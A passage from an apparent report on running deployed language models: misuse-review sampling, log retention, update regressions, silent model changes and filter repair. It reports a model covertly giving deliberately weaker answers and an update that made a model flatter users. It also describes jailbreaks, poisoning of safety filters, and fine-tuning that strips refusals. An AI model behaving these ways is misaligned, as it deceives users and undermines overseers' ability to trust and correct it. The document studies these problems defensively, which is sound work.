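(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If staff read 10,000 sampled conversations and find no misuse, the 95% upper bound on the misuse rate is about 3 in 10,000. A service with 10 million conversations could therefore contain 3,000 cases of misuse and still yield a sample with none one time in 20. The sample rules out widespread misuse, but to show that there are no more than 100 cases in the 10 million, staff would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find nothing, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

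The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only a share s, the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

If reviewers recognise 60% of cases, the limit rises from 3,000 cases to 5,000, and if they recognise 30%, it rises to 10,000. They may recognise almost none of the conversations that look innocent, such as the pieces of a divided project, in which case a clean sample provides almost no information about how common those conversations are.

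Anthropic's search of the contractor transcripts shows how little a small sample can rule out. All 30 transcripts sampled from the red-teaming group's 378 were clean, but the group could still contain about 34 worrying ones at the same level of confidence. A malicious worker would also have blended in best in this group, because asking for dangerous material was the job. Anthropic writes that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got hired by one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have given the access needed. Reading the other 348 transcripts would have taken little effort compared with searching 133 million exchanges.

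A random sample can bound the rate of misuse only in the traffic from which the operator drew it. If a fifth of a service's conversations fall under zero-retention contracts, a clean sample of the rest provides no evidence about that fifth, and people who want to avoid attention have a reason to use those contracts. Operators can find more cases by reading conversations that look suspicious, but that selection is not random and gives no bound. Operators therefore need both random sampling and targeted review.

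### Logs as a target

Recording more and keeping it longer could address many of these limits, but conversations can contain medical details, passwords and business plans, so other people want to obtain a complete log.

In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet. It held more than a million lines of logs, including secret keys and plain-text chat histories in entries dating from 6 January. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz reported the problem. There was no clear sign that anybody had abused the chats, but CPO Magazine points out that a routine scan of DeepSeek's public domains was enough to find the database, so others may have found it before Wiz. Anyone who did would have had full control over it and could have changed or deleted entries, so the exposure endangered the operator's evidence as well as users' privacy.

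Courts can obtain logs too. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to examine what ChatGPT has told its users. In May 2025, a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* recounts. The order covered chats that users had erased themselves. That duty ended on 26 September 2025, according to TechRound (2025), so OpenAI could again delete new chats on its normal schedule.

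In the continuing dispute over old chats, the Times had first asked for 120 million logs and OpenAI had offered 20 million, The Decoder (2025) reports. OpenAI later resisted handing over even those 20 million, arguing that 99.99% of them, all but about 2,000, had nothing to do with the case. The logs were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

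On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order requiring OpenAI to produce the full sample of 20 million chat logs in anonymised form. He rejected the company's privacy objection and its proposal to search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. On 9 March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

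None of these users was involved in the dispute. A court order can override a provider's promise to delete conversations after 30 days, but a provider that never stored them has nothing to preserve. OpenAI said that, for this reason, the preservation order did not affect zero-retention customers.

### How long to keep conversations

The amount of text someone could get by stealing the log or obtaining a court order grows in proportion to the retention period. A service with 10 million requests a day holds 300 million requests if it deletes them after 30 days, and about 3.65 billion if it deletes them after a year.

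The main argument for keeping text at all is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state espionage, data extortion and repeated jailbreak attempts as examples. Anthropic has therefore required 30 days' retention for its most capable models since 9 June 2026, even for businesses that previously had zero retention. Retention can also protect customers. rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen thieves use stolen keys to attack the keys' owners, and that Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. The case for retention would be stronger with figures on how many attacks each additional week reveals.

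Thirty days is still shorter than some of Anthropic's delays in the previous section, which lasted months, and the eleven-month contractor gap. The records in those cases came from the company's own tests, staff and contractors. If it had deleted them after 30 days, it could have searched only the last month of the contractors' conversations. An operator could reasonably keep records of its own tests for years and customers' conversations for weeks, since the test records contain little private information and have already proved useful long afterwards.

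Requiring data retention also drives customers away. Many businesses declined to use Anthropic's Fable 5 under the new rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Customers may switch to rivals that don't require retention, where misuse is harder to detect.

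Strict access rules reduce the danger from the provider's own staff. By default, nobody at Anthropic can read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. These rules offer little protection against a court order, and a flagged conversation can be kept for up to two years.

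### Testing the compromises

*Aggregation.* An operator can keep counts and group summaries and delete the conversations. The insurer would still see that requests to change bank details had tripled, but not which customers had made them. The privacy thresholds that make such summaries safe remove small groups, and so also remove a lone attacker. Anthropic turns those thresholds off when it uses Clio to look for misuse. Summaries also cover only what somebody decided to measure beforehand. Anthropic searched eleven months of contractor conversations for dangerous biology, which it could not have done with only a weekly count of topics.

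Redaction software can remove names, addresses and account numbers before logs are stored. This limits the damage if the logs are stolen, although the remaining text may still identify the user. Redaction is also slow and imperfect at scale. OpenAI estimated that anonymising 20 million chats would take about 12 weeks. If each chat contained one identifying detail and the software caught 99% of them, 200,000 would remain. Redaction can also remove evidence that investigators need. In the insurer's prompt injection case, the most important fact was the outside address that received the customer's file. An operator can instead use a secret key to replace each address with a code that is always the same for that address. Analysts can then link events without knowing the address, and a second team holds the key for serious cases.

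OpenAI reserves the right to apply a rule it calls Safety Retention to specific zero-retention customers where severe risks make it necessary. Under this rule, it may keep and read only the content that its classifiers flag as a possible violation. This is a large gain in privacy. In the example of 10 million daily requests, an operator using the first monitor would keep about 10,100, or 0.1%. But the operator could no longer look for harmful requests that the monitor missed, so it could not measure the true positive rate on real traffic.

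Keeping logs only after a flag works worst against slow campaigns. If an attacker sends 50 requests and each has a 1% chance of raising a flag, there is a 39% chance of at least one flag, and by then the earlier requests are gone. Keeping everything for 30 days and then deleting it unless something has raised a flag avoids much of this problem, and is essentially the rule Anthropic adopted in June. If logs had been kept only after a flag, there would have been nothing to search after the contractor gap, because the fault that stopped the filters also stopped the flags.

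Both companies now propose to leave the records with the customer and let the provider's software examine them there. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the scheme in phases from autumn 2026. Meanwhile, Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible businesses can use the general-release Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications.

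OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, also sends full alerts to the customer, while OpenAI learns only the category and severity of each (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). A customer who wants to contest a decision can share the conversation.

This is the most promising of the compromises, because it preserves history without giving the provider one enormous store of it. It still requires trust. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a provider's software has to decrypt and read the text even if its employees cannot. As of August, it adds, neither company had published an independent audit or addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. OpenAI rules out human review "unless required by applicable law" for another variant, in which the encrypted logs stay on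 its own infrastructure.

The arrangement works best when the customer is the victim, as with a stolen key or a dishonest employee. If the customer is a front company for an espionage group, the attackers receive the full alert and learn which activity to change. OpenAI would still receive the category and severity and could close the account, but it would have to decide whether to do so without reading the conversation. It also becomes harder to link accounts across customers when each customer holds its own records under its own key.

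## How updates change behaviour, and how operators test them

Operators cause many of the changes that show up in their own logs. They retrain a model, reword its system prompt, add documents for it to search or install faster serving software. Any of these updates can change behaviour that the operator meant to leave alone, including the refusals and checks that keep the system safe.

### Why a small change spreads

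In conventional software, changing how an insurer calculates premiums seldom affects how it prints letters, because separate code does each job. A language model uses many of the same weights for every subject, so training it on one subject also shifts its answers on others. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) trained a version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, on 1,000 examples of computer code. After only 42 training steps, their statistical test had a better than even chance of detecting a change in how the model continued Wikipedia passages.

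A system prompt has wide effects because it is part of the model's input for every answer. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic instructed Claude Code to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final answer. Anthropic wanted to make a wordy new model briefer, and several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. While investigating user complaints, engineers removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after adding it, according to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

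Changes to data and software can affect behaviour just as indirectly. If the insurer adds old policy booklets to its assistant's document store, a question about current cover may bring up a rule from 2019. In March 2026, Anthropic tried to reduce computation by deleting Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the software to delete it again at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test.

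### Counting what an update breaks

A regression is something that worked, or was safe, before an update and no longer is. Overall accuracy doesn't show regressions. Suppose a new version of the insurer's fraud model raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. It may have fixed 6% of all cases and broken 4% (90 + 6 − 4 = 92). Out of 10,000 claims, it would then get 400 wrong that the old version got right. With the same two accuracy figures, the update could have broken anywhere from 0% to 8% of cases. The maximum is 8% because the new version can fix at most the 10% of cases that the old one got wrong.

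To find regressions, the operator has to run both versions on the same cases and compare the results case by case. This method can also detect a difference in accuracy with fewer cases. If an update fixes 60 of 1,000 cases and breaks 40, for a net gain of 20, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If the operator instead tested each version on a different set of 1,000 cases and got 900 and 920 right answers, the gain would also be 20, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time.

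Some apparent breakages after a chat model is updated come only from randomness in its answers. The operator can measure this by running the old version twice on the same test cases. If 3% of cases go from right to wrong between those two runs, most of a 4% breakage rate between the old and new versions is noise.

Which cases regress also matters more than how many. One of the 40 broken cases may test whether the assistant refuses to change a customer's bank details without an identity check. Operators should therefore keep a separate list of security cases and investigate every failure on it, even when the overall result is good.

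### Harmless training can weaken safety

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning for another purpose can partly undo that training. Fine-tuning is additional training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers raised the share of harmful test requests the model fulfilled from about 6% to about 32%.

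In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues later suggested a reason. They found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, such as the opening of a refusal, so a small shift in the weights can be enough to get the model past that opening. Restricting how much fine-tuning could change those first tokens preserved more of the refusals.

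Besides weakening refusals, training on a narrow task can make a model behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a selection of unrelated questions. The training data was not harmless, but it contained nothing about the subjects of those questions.

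These experiments used older models, so the rates for current ones may differ. An insurer that fine-tunes a rented model on its own letters should still repeat every safety test afterwards, because the supplier's published results are for the model before fine-tuning.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

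The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through review. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured flattery. Safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives two groups of users different versions, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the numbers and released the update.

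The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had probably helped make the model too agreeable. A model that has learned to please its raters will do well in a test based on their ratings. Operators should therefore include at least one measure that was not used in training.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after the release, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and began a full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new problems.

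OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, test for flattery before release, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B results are good.

### Three faults in serving Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that three separate server faults, not new training, made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

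| Fault | Start | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers, at first for 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 | New routing from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; errors in program code | Rollback on 2 September |
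| A change to the code that picks each token, which exposed a compiler bug | 25–26 August | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | Rollbacks from 4 September, model by model |

The first fault got worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. About 30% of Claude Code users during the period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some were affected much more than others, because a user's later messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

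The third fault was a compiler bug that had been hidden by a workaround engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem. In August they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause of that problem. The bug appeared only under certain conditions, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's usual checks were benchmarks, safety tests, performance measures, spot checks and a first release to a small group. They missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The first fault was also hard to detect. If Claude answered 60% of misrouted requests correctly instead of 90%, a fault affecting 0.8% of requests would lower overall accuracy by 0.24 percentage points, while a benchmark of 1,000 questions has a margin of error of nearly two points.

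Some users noticed sooner and began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual complaints until late in the month, when Anthropic opened an investigation. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed contradictory. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. A shared timeline of complaints and updates would have made the connection easier to see.

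Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when engineers may read conversations, especially those users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers could not see many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. Anthropic kept these limits and promised better tools for investigating the problems users report. It also promised to test quality continuously on the live service, because a test on a separate copy cannot detect live requests going to the wrong servers.

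### A release, step by step

Suppose the insurer wants to move its assistant to a newer model. A careful release has six steps, and the new version must pass each one before moving to the next.

1. *Fixed test suite.* The insurer runs both versions on the same saved questions, including past incidents and its list of security cases. It sets the pass marks beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the result. It tests the whole system, with the real prompt, filters and tools, because a new model may react differently to an old prompt.
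2. *Attack tests.* Staff or automated tools try to make the assistant reveal another customer's data or follow instructions hidden in a repair estimate. They include new attempts as well as saved ones, since developers may already have trained the model on well-known attacks.
3. *Shadow running.* The new version receives copies of live requests, but customers see only the old version's answers. Its tools must be imitations, or the assistant would pay each claim twice. The method is weak for long conversations, because the customer's next message responds to an answer that the new version did not give.
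4. *A small share of traffic.* Perhaps 1% to 5% of customers get the new version. The insurer assigns whole customers, not single messages, so that nobody switches versions in the middle of a conversation.
5. *Widening.* The share rises in stages, perhaps to 20%, 50% and 100%, with a waiting period at each stage. Some faults need time to appear, as Anthropic's deletion bug did, because it affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour.
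6. *Rollback.* If a measure crosses a limit set in advance, the insurer returns to the old version. It must have kept the old model, prompt, filters and settings together, and must have practised the switch.

The small group in the fourth step has to include every kind of machine that will run the new version. Anthropic serves Claude on three types of chip, and the fault that produced Thai characters occurred on only one of them, so it would not have appeared in a trial on the other two.

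Rollback restores the earlier software, but it cannot undo what the system has already done, such as sending an email or giving bad advice. It may also reopen a security hole that the update had closed. If the insurer rents its model, rollback depends on the supplier still offering the old version. A change to the system prompt can reduce the harm in the meantime, as it did for OpenAI, but that change is also an update and needs its own tests.

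### How many requests a comparison needs

The small share of traffic reveals crashes and common faults quickly, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. Suppose the old version gives an unsafe answer to 0.1% of requests, and the operator wants to know if the new version's rate is 0.2%. The approximate number of requests needed for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

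Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where there is none to 5% (the significance level), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (the test's power). With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, the operator needs about 23,500 requests per version and would expect about 24 unsafe answers from the old version and 47 from the new one.

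A service with 10 million requests a day can collect the 23,500 requests needed from 1% of its traffic in under six hours. An insurer with 2,000 requests a day would need 235 days at a 5% share, or 12 days if it ran the new version in shadow on all its traffic. If the rates being compared were ten times lower, at 0.01% and 0.02%, each of these tests would take about ten times as long.

The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises each unsafe answer. If a monitor catches every unsafe answer but also flags 0.1% of safe ones, the apparent rates become roughly 0.2% and 0.3%, and the operator needs about 39,000 requests per version. Requests from the same customer also resemble one another, so 23,500 requests from 500 customers provide less evidence than one request each from 23,500 customers.

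Attack tests need far fewer requests because they concentrate on difficult cases. If the old version fails 10% of them and the new one 20%, about 200 attempts per version are enough to detect the difference. A small deployer should therefore rely mainly on attack tests for rare harms, but these tests cover only the attacks somebody thought of.

Operators also tend to check the results every day, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If they check after each of ten equal batches and stop at the first difference that passes the 5% level, that chance is about 19%. They can avoid this by fixing the number of requests in advance or by using a test designed for repeated checks. Missing a real increase in unsafe answers is more dangerous than a false alarm. With 80% power, the test misses a real doubling of unsafe answers one time in five, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean that the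 update is safe.

### Pinned versions and forced moves

A deployer that rents a model can run these tests only if it knows when the model is about to change. Many suppliers offer pinned versions, as the 2023 guidelines recommend, alongside a general name that is updated to point to newer versions. Pinned versions often have a date in the name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`.

Pinning a model name prevents fewer changes than many customers assume. Anthropic's three faults changed Claude's answers even though no customer had switched models. Suppliers can also change the filters, hardware and serving software behind a pinned name.

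Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, measured how many configurations a single model name can refer to. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same request 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. OpenAI's older interface returns a code with each answer, identifying the configuration that produced it. The four pinned versions returned between 37 and 163 different codes each, and no code accounted for more than 19% of any version's answers.

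They conclude that a safety finding about a named model may not apply to the system later served under that name. An auditor who certifies a model in March cannot confirm from its name that customers get the same system in May. However, a new code may reflect only different hardware or software and need not mean a noticeable change in behaviour. OpenAI has also marked the field for these codes as obsolete and left it out of its newer interface.

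Suppliers eventually withdraw old versions, and deployers must then switch whether or not they are ready. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for one small Mistral model to an entirely different, larger model. It recorded the change in its public log, but an unmonitored application would have kept requesting the old model by name and received answers from the new one.

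A new model can also have regressions that the developer has fixed only in its own product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that some responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse. Anthropic dealt with most of this by changing the system prompt of its chat service. A company that uses its own system prompt with the model doesn't automatically get that correction.

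Deployers can prepare for a forced move to a new model by keeping their test suite ready and starting work on the replacement as soon as the supplier announces a retirement date. To detect unannounced changes, they can send the model a small set of fixed questions every day and compare the answers with earlier ones.

### Detecting a silent change from outside

Comparing scores on a standard benchmark is an insensitive way to check whether a model has changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) points out that a cheaper, compressed version can score almost as well as the original, and that a supplier can blame a small drop on the temperature setting.

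Gao and colleagues compare the wording of the answers instead. Their test works in four steps.

1. The tester chooses 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from a trusted source, such as the original open weights or the same service at an earlier date.
2. The tester collects the same number from the service under test.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. "The claim is fully covered" and "The claim is not covered" match at four of five positions if every word is one token.
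4. It uses these counts as the measure of similarity in maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic introduced earlier for drift. A high value suggests that the models differ.

In simulations with a 5% false alarm rate, the test's median power to detect compressed or watermarked models was 77.4%, but it was much lower for the mildest form of compression. (Compression here means storing the weights with less precision, and a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text.) In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints, which are addresses where companies offer particular models. All 31 offered Llama models whose original weights were public. The test found that 11 differed from those weights, while false alarms would explain only one or two. Each check cost less than a dollar.

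Later methods made continuous monitoring affordable. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. Some services also return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. These values fluctuate a little from request to request, so the method averages them over many requests and compares two periods:

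S = average over tokens of |average log probability before − average log probability after|

As in the drift tests, the method shuffles the requests to check whether S could be due to chance. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned the necessary values.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. The researchers look for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost equally likely. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the weights usually breaks the tie, so that the same token appears every time. The researchers send five such prompts three times each. An unchanged model that picks each token half the time has a one-in-four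 chance of giving three identical replies to one prompt, and would do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 tests.

| Method | What the service must return | Hourly checks for a year, at about GPT-4.1's price | Result on commercial services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Text | $146 | 11 of 31 endpoints differed from the original weights |
| Log probabilities | Text and log probabilities | $0.14 | 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints in just over four months |
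| Tied prompts | Text | $2.20 | 8 of 53 endpoints changed in 23 days |

One of the eight changes was Together AI's redirected Mistral model, so the last method has at least one confirmed success. None of the 37 suspected changes has been confirmed. The researchers asked four providers about earlier ones. Two did not reply and two said they could not share details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. Thirty-four of the 37 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect a host to run exactly the published weights.

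The same survey found no changes at 19 OpenAI endpoints during 2025. It covered a different period from Ristea and Mavroudis, but together the results suggest that many of the configurations behind a pinned name behave almost identically. A deployer that raised an alarm at every new code would get many alarms and learn little from them.

All these tests can detect a difference but not its cause. New hardware, a rewritten system prompt and a hidden backdoor may look the same, so a deployer should respond to an alarm by running its own safety tests. A pass proves even less than an alarm, because a test covers only the answers it samples, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) notes after applying the test from Gao and colleagues to unofficial resellers. A dishonest supplier could also recognise test requests and send them to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore designed the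 test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* to avoid recognisable query patterns.

Suppliers could provide better proof. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a scheme in which the supplier uses confidential computing and signs each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and settings, so the customer could see any change to them. The scheme needs the supplier's cooperation, and nobody yet has the key management to run it for commercial AI at scale.

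### The hidden restrictions in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction that general tests of this kind would probably have missed. When the system detected a request about building frontier language models, such as designing the infrastructure to train them, it deliberately gave a less useful answer without telling the user. For risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, it openly passed them to an older model.

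The 319-page system card disclosed the policy, but users could not tell when it applied to them. Willison (2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since replaced. The card listed three possible methods: altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, and adding a small set of specially trained weights. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

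At that rate, 250 randomly chosen requests would have only about a 7% chance of including at least one affected request. A tester could have asked about the restricted subjects directly, but would have had nothing to compare the answers with, because the restriction had been there since the first day and only a few approved partners had access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports a fierce reaction to the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called it "secret sabotage". Other critics objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own research while weakening it for everyone else's. If a model may give deliberately poor answers, a deployer who gets a bad one cannot tell whether a safeguard or a regression caused it, and may spend days looking for a fault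 in its own software.

Anthropic apologised and reversed the policy within two days. In Anthropic's own apps, flagged requests now go visibly to an older Claude model. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal by default, with a stated reason that they can log and count.

In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic said it originally hid the safeguard because attackers can probe a visible one to find its limits, so a visible one takes longer to build. It said a hidden safeguard can also target requests more narrowly and cause fewer false positives, and warned that users might see more of them after the change. Fewer false positives are a real advantage, but customers can't report the ones they can't see, so the operator of a hidden safeguard doesn't receive the complaints that would reveal its mistakes.

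### Change plans approved in advance

Medical regulation is stricter about updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices before sale, including software that uses AI. If every significant change needed a new application, manufacturers would have a reason to leave an outdated model in use. A predetermined change control plan lets them get certain changes approved as part of the first application. They can then make those changes without applying again, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024).

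The FDA issued guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and a further version on 18 August 2025, National Law Review reports. A plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises them:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

For example, the maker of software that detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it each year on images from new hospitals. The plan could require the new version to find at least 95% of bleeds in a test set that the developers never use for training, and to perform no worse than the old version on any type of scanner. If the new version meets both conditions, the maker may release it; otherwise the old version stays in use, even if the new one has improved in other ways.

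Such a plan sets the pass mark before anyone has a finished update to defend. OpenAI had no comparable rule in April 2025, when it had to weigh its testers' doubts against good metrics after it had already prepared the release.

The approach suits a device with one narrow task and a measurable right answer. A general chat model has no complete list of tasks, and its developer may change it every few weeks in ways that nobody could have described a year earlier. An approved plan would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o only if it included a test for it. The insurer could still use the method for the narrow parts of its system. For example, it could decide in advance to block any update if the assistant changes bank details without an identity check in any of 1,000 attempts. By the rule of three used earlier, passing that test would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate on such attempts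 is below about 0.3%.

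## Repairing weaknesses and protecting the update channel

If the insurer's mail tool accepts any recipient, a programmer can usually find the faulty line, correct it and write a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. A weakness in a language model can't be fixed by correcting one line, because the same weights serve many tasks. Operators therefore mostly change something around the model, or else retrain it and check what else has changed.

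### Kinds of repair

After the prompt injection, the insurer could choose among several repairs. The times below are rough.

| Repair | Usual time | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Hours to days | One fault, wherever the patched code runs | Usually few, and ordinary tests catch most of them |
| Changed system prompt | Minutes to hours | Every answer, though the model may not obey | Can alter unrelated answers |
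| New or retrained filter | Hours to days | Text that resembles the filter's training examples | Blocks some harmless requests |
| Narrower tool permissions | Minutes to hours | Every route to the forbidden action | Stops honest tasks that need the action |
| Retrained model | Weeks or longer | The behaviour itself, on every subject | Can break other behaviour, including refusals |

Narrowing an AI system's permissions is the closest equivalent to a software patch. If the mail tool sends files only to the address in the customer's own record, no hidden instruction can get them sent elsewhere, however persuasive it is. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which agencies from eight countries issued jointly, recommends giving AI software only the permissions it needs for its task. The model is still as easy to mislead as before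 and may still give the handler a false summary. Handlers also lose the convenience of having the assistant mail a file to a garage.

Retraining is the deepest fix and the hardest to check, because it can cause regressions anywhere in the model's behaviour. NCSC's *Machine learning principles* therefore advises operators to treat a retrained model as a new one. The insurer could sensibly restrict the mail tool within the hour, add a filter over the following days, and relax the restriction only if a later model passes the attack tests.

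### Rapid response

Filters need regular repair because attackers invent new techniques. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a widely used filter that blocked 72% of plainly worded harmful requests. For three kinds of jailbreak missing from its training data, the filter blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes accepting that some attacks will succeed and repairing the filter quickly after the first few. The method that worked best has four steps.

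1. The operator finds a successful jailbreak, through its own monitoring or a report from a researcher.
2. A language model summarises the technique and writes up to 1,000 variants of the example, aimed at other harmful subjects.
3. The operator fine-tunes the filter on the example, the variants and a collection of ordinary requests.
4. It adjusts the filter's threshold so that the share of harmless requests refused stays about the same.

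The researchers tried this with six jailbreak techniques on three language models, each behind the same small filter. After a single example of each technique, the success rate of new attacks of the same kind fell by 99.6% on average. For altered versions that the filter had not seen, it fell by 93.6%.

They also tested four other repairs, including text-matching rules written by a language model. The rules cut the success of the original techniques more than fifteenfold but worked much less well against altered versions. When the filter was retrained on only the original examples, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over the original and altered techniques, compared with about 1.3% when it was retrained with the full set of variants.

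A 93.6% reduction in attack success is less protection than it seems if an attacker can keep trying. If a technique worked half the time before the repair, altered versions of it would succeed 3.2% of the time afterward, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. The operator therefore still has to notice accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly.

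The experiment also assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, since an unnoticed one provides no example to learn from. Peng and colleagues concede that the approach suits misuse that takes many exchanges, because a repair comes too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. All five repairs made the system refuse ordinary requests somewhat more often. The increase was smallest for the retrained filter, partly because its training requests came from the same collection as the test requests.

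### Learning from users

Rapid response adds text written by attackers to a filter's training data. It is a form of continual learning, which NCSC defines as any arrangement in which data collected during operation affect a model's behaviour. Continual learning helps a system keep up with drift and makes it harder to attack because it keeps changing, but it also lets people the operator has no reason to trust change how the system works.

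The best-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had got it to post racist abuse, and Microsoft took it offline. Tay is imperfect evidence of poisoned learning, because some of its worst messages came from a feature that repeated what users told it to say.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses rapid response in its production safeguards. In the paper's experiments, poisoning 1% of the training data could, in the worst cases, make a filter flag every harmless sample of a certain kind or miss 96% of jailbreaks. There is less evidence about how often attackers do this. NCSC New Zealand states that adversaries are already poisoning training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it names none of them.

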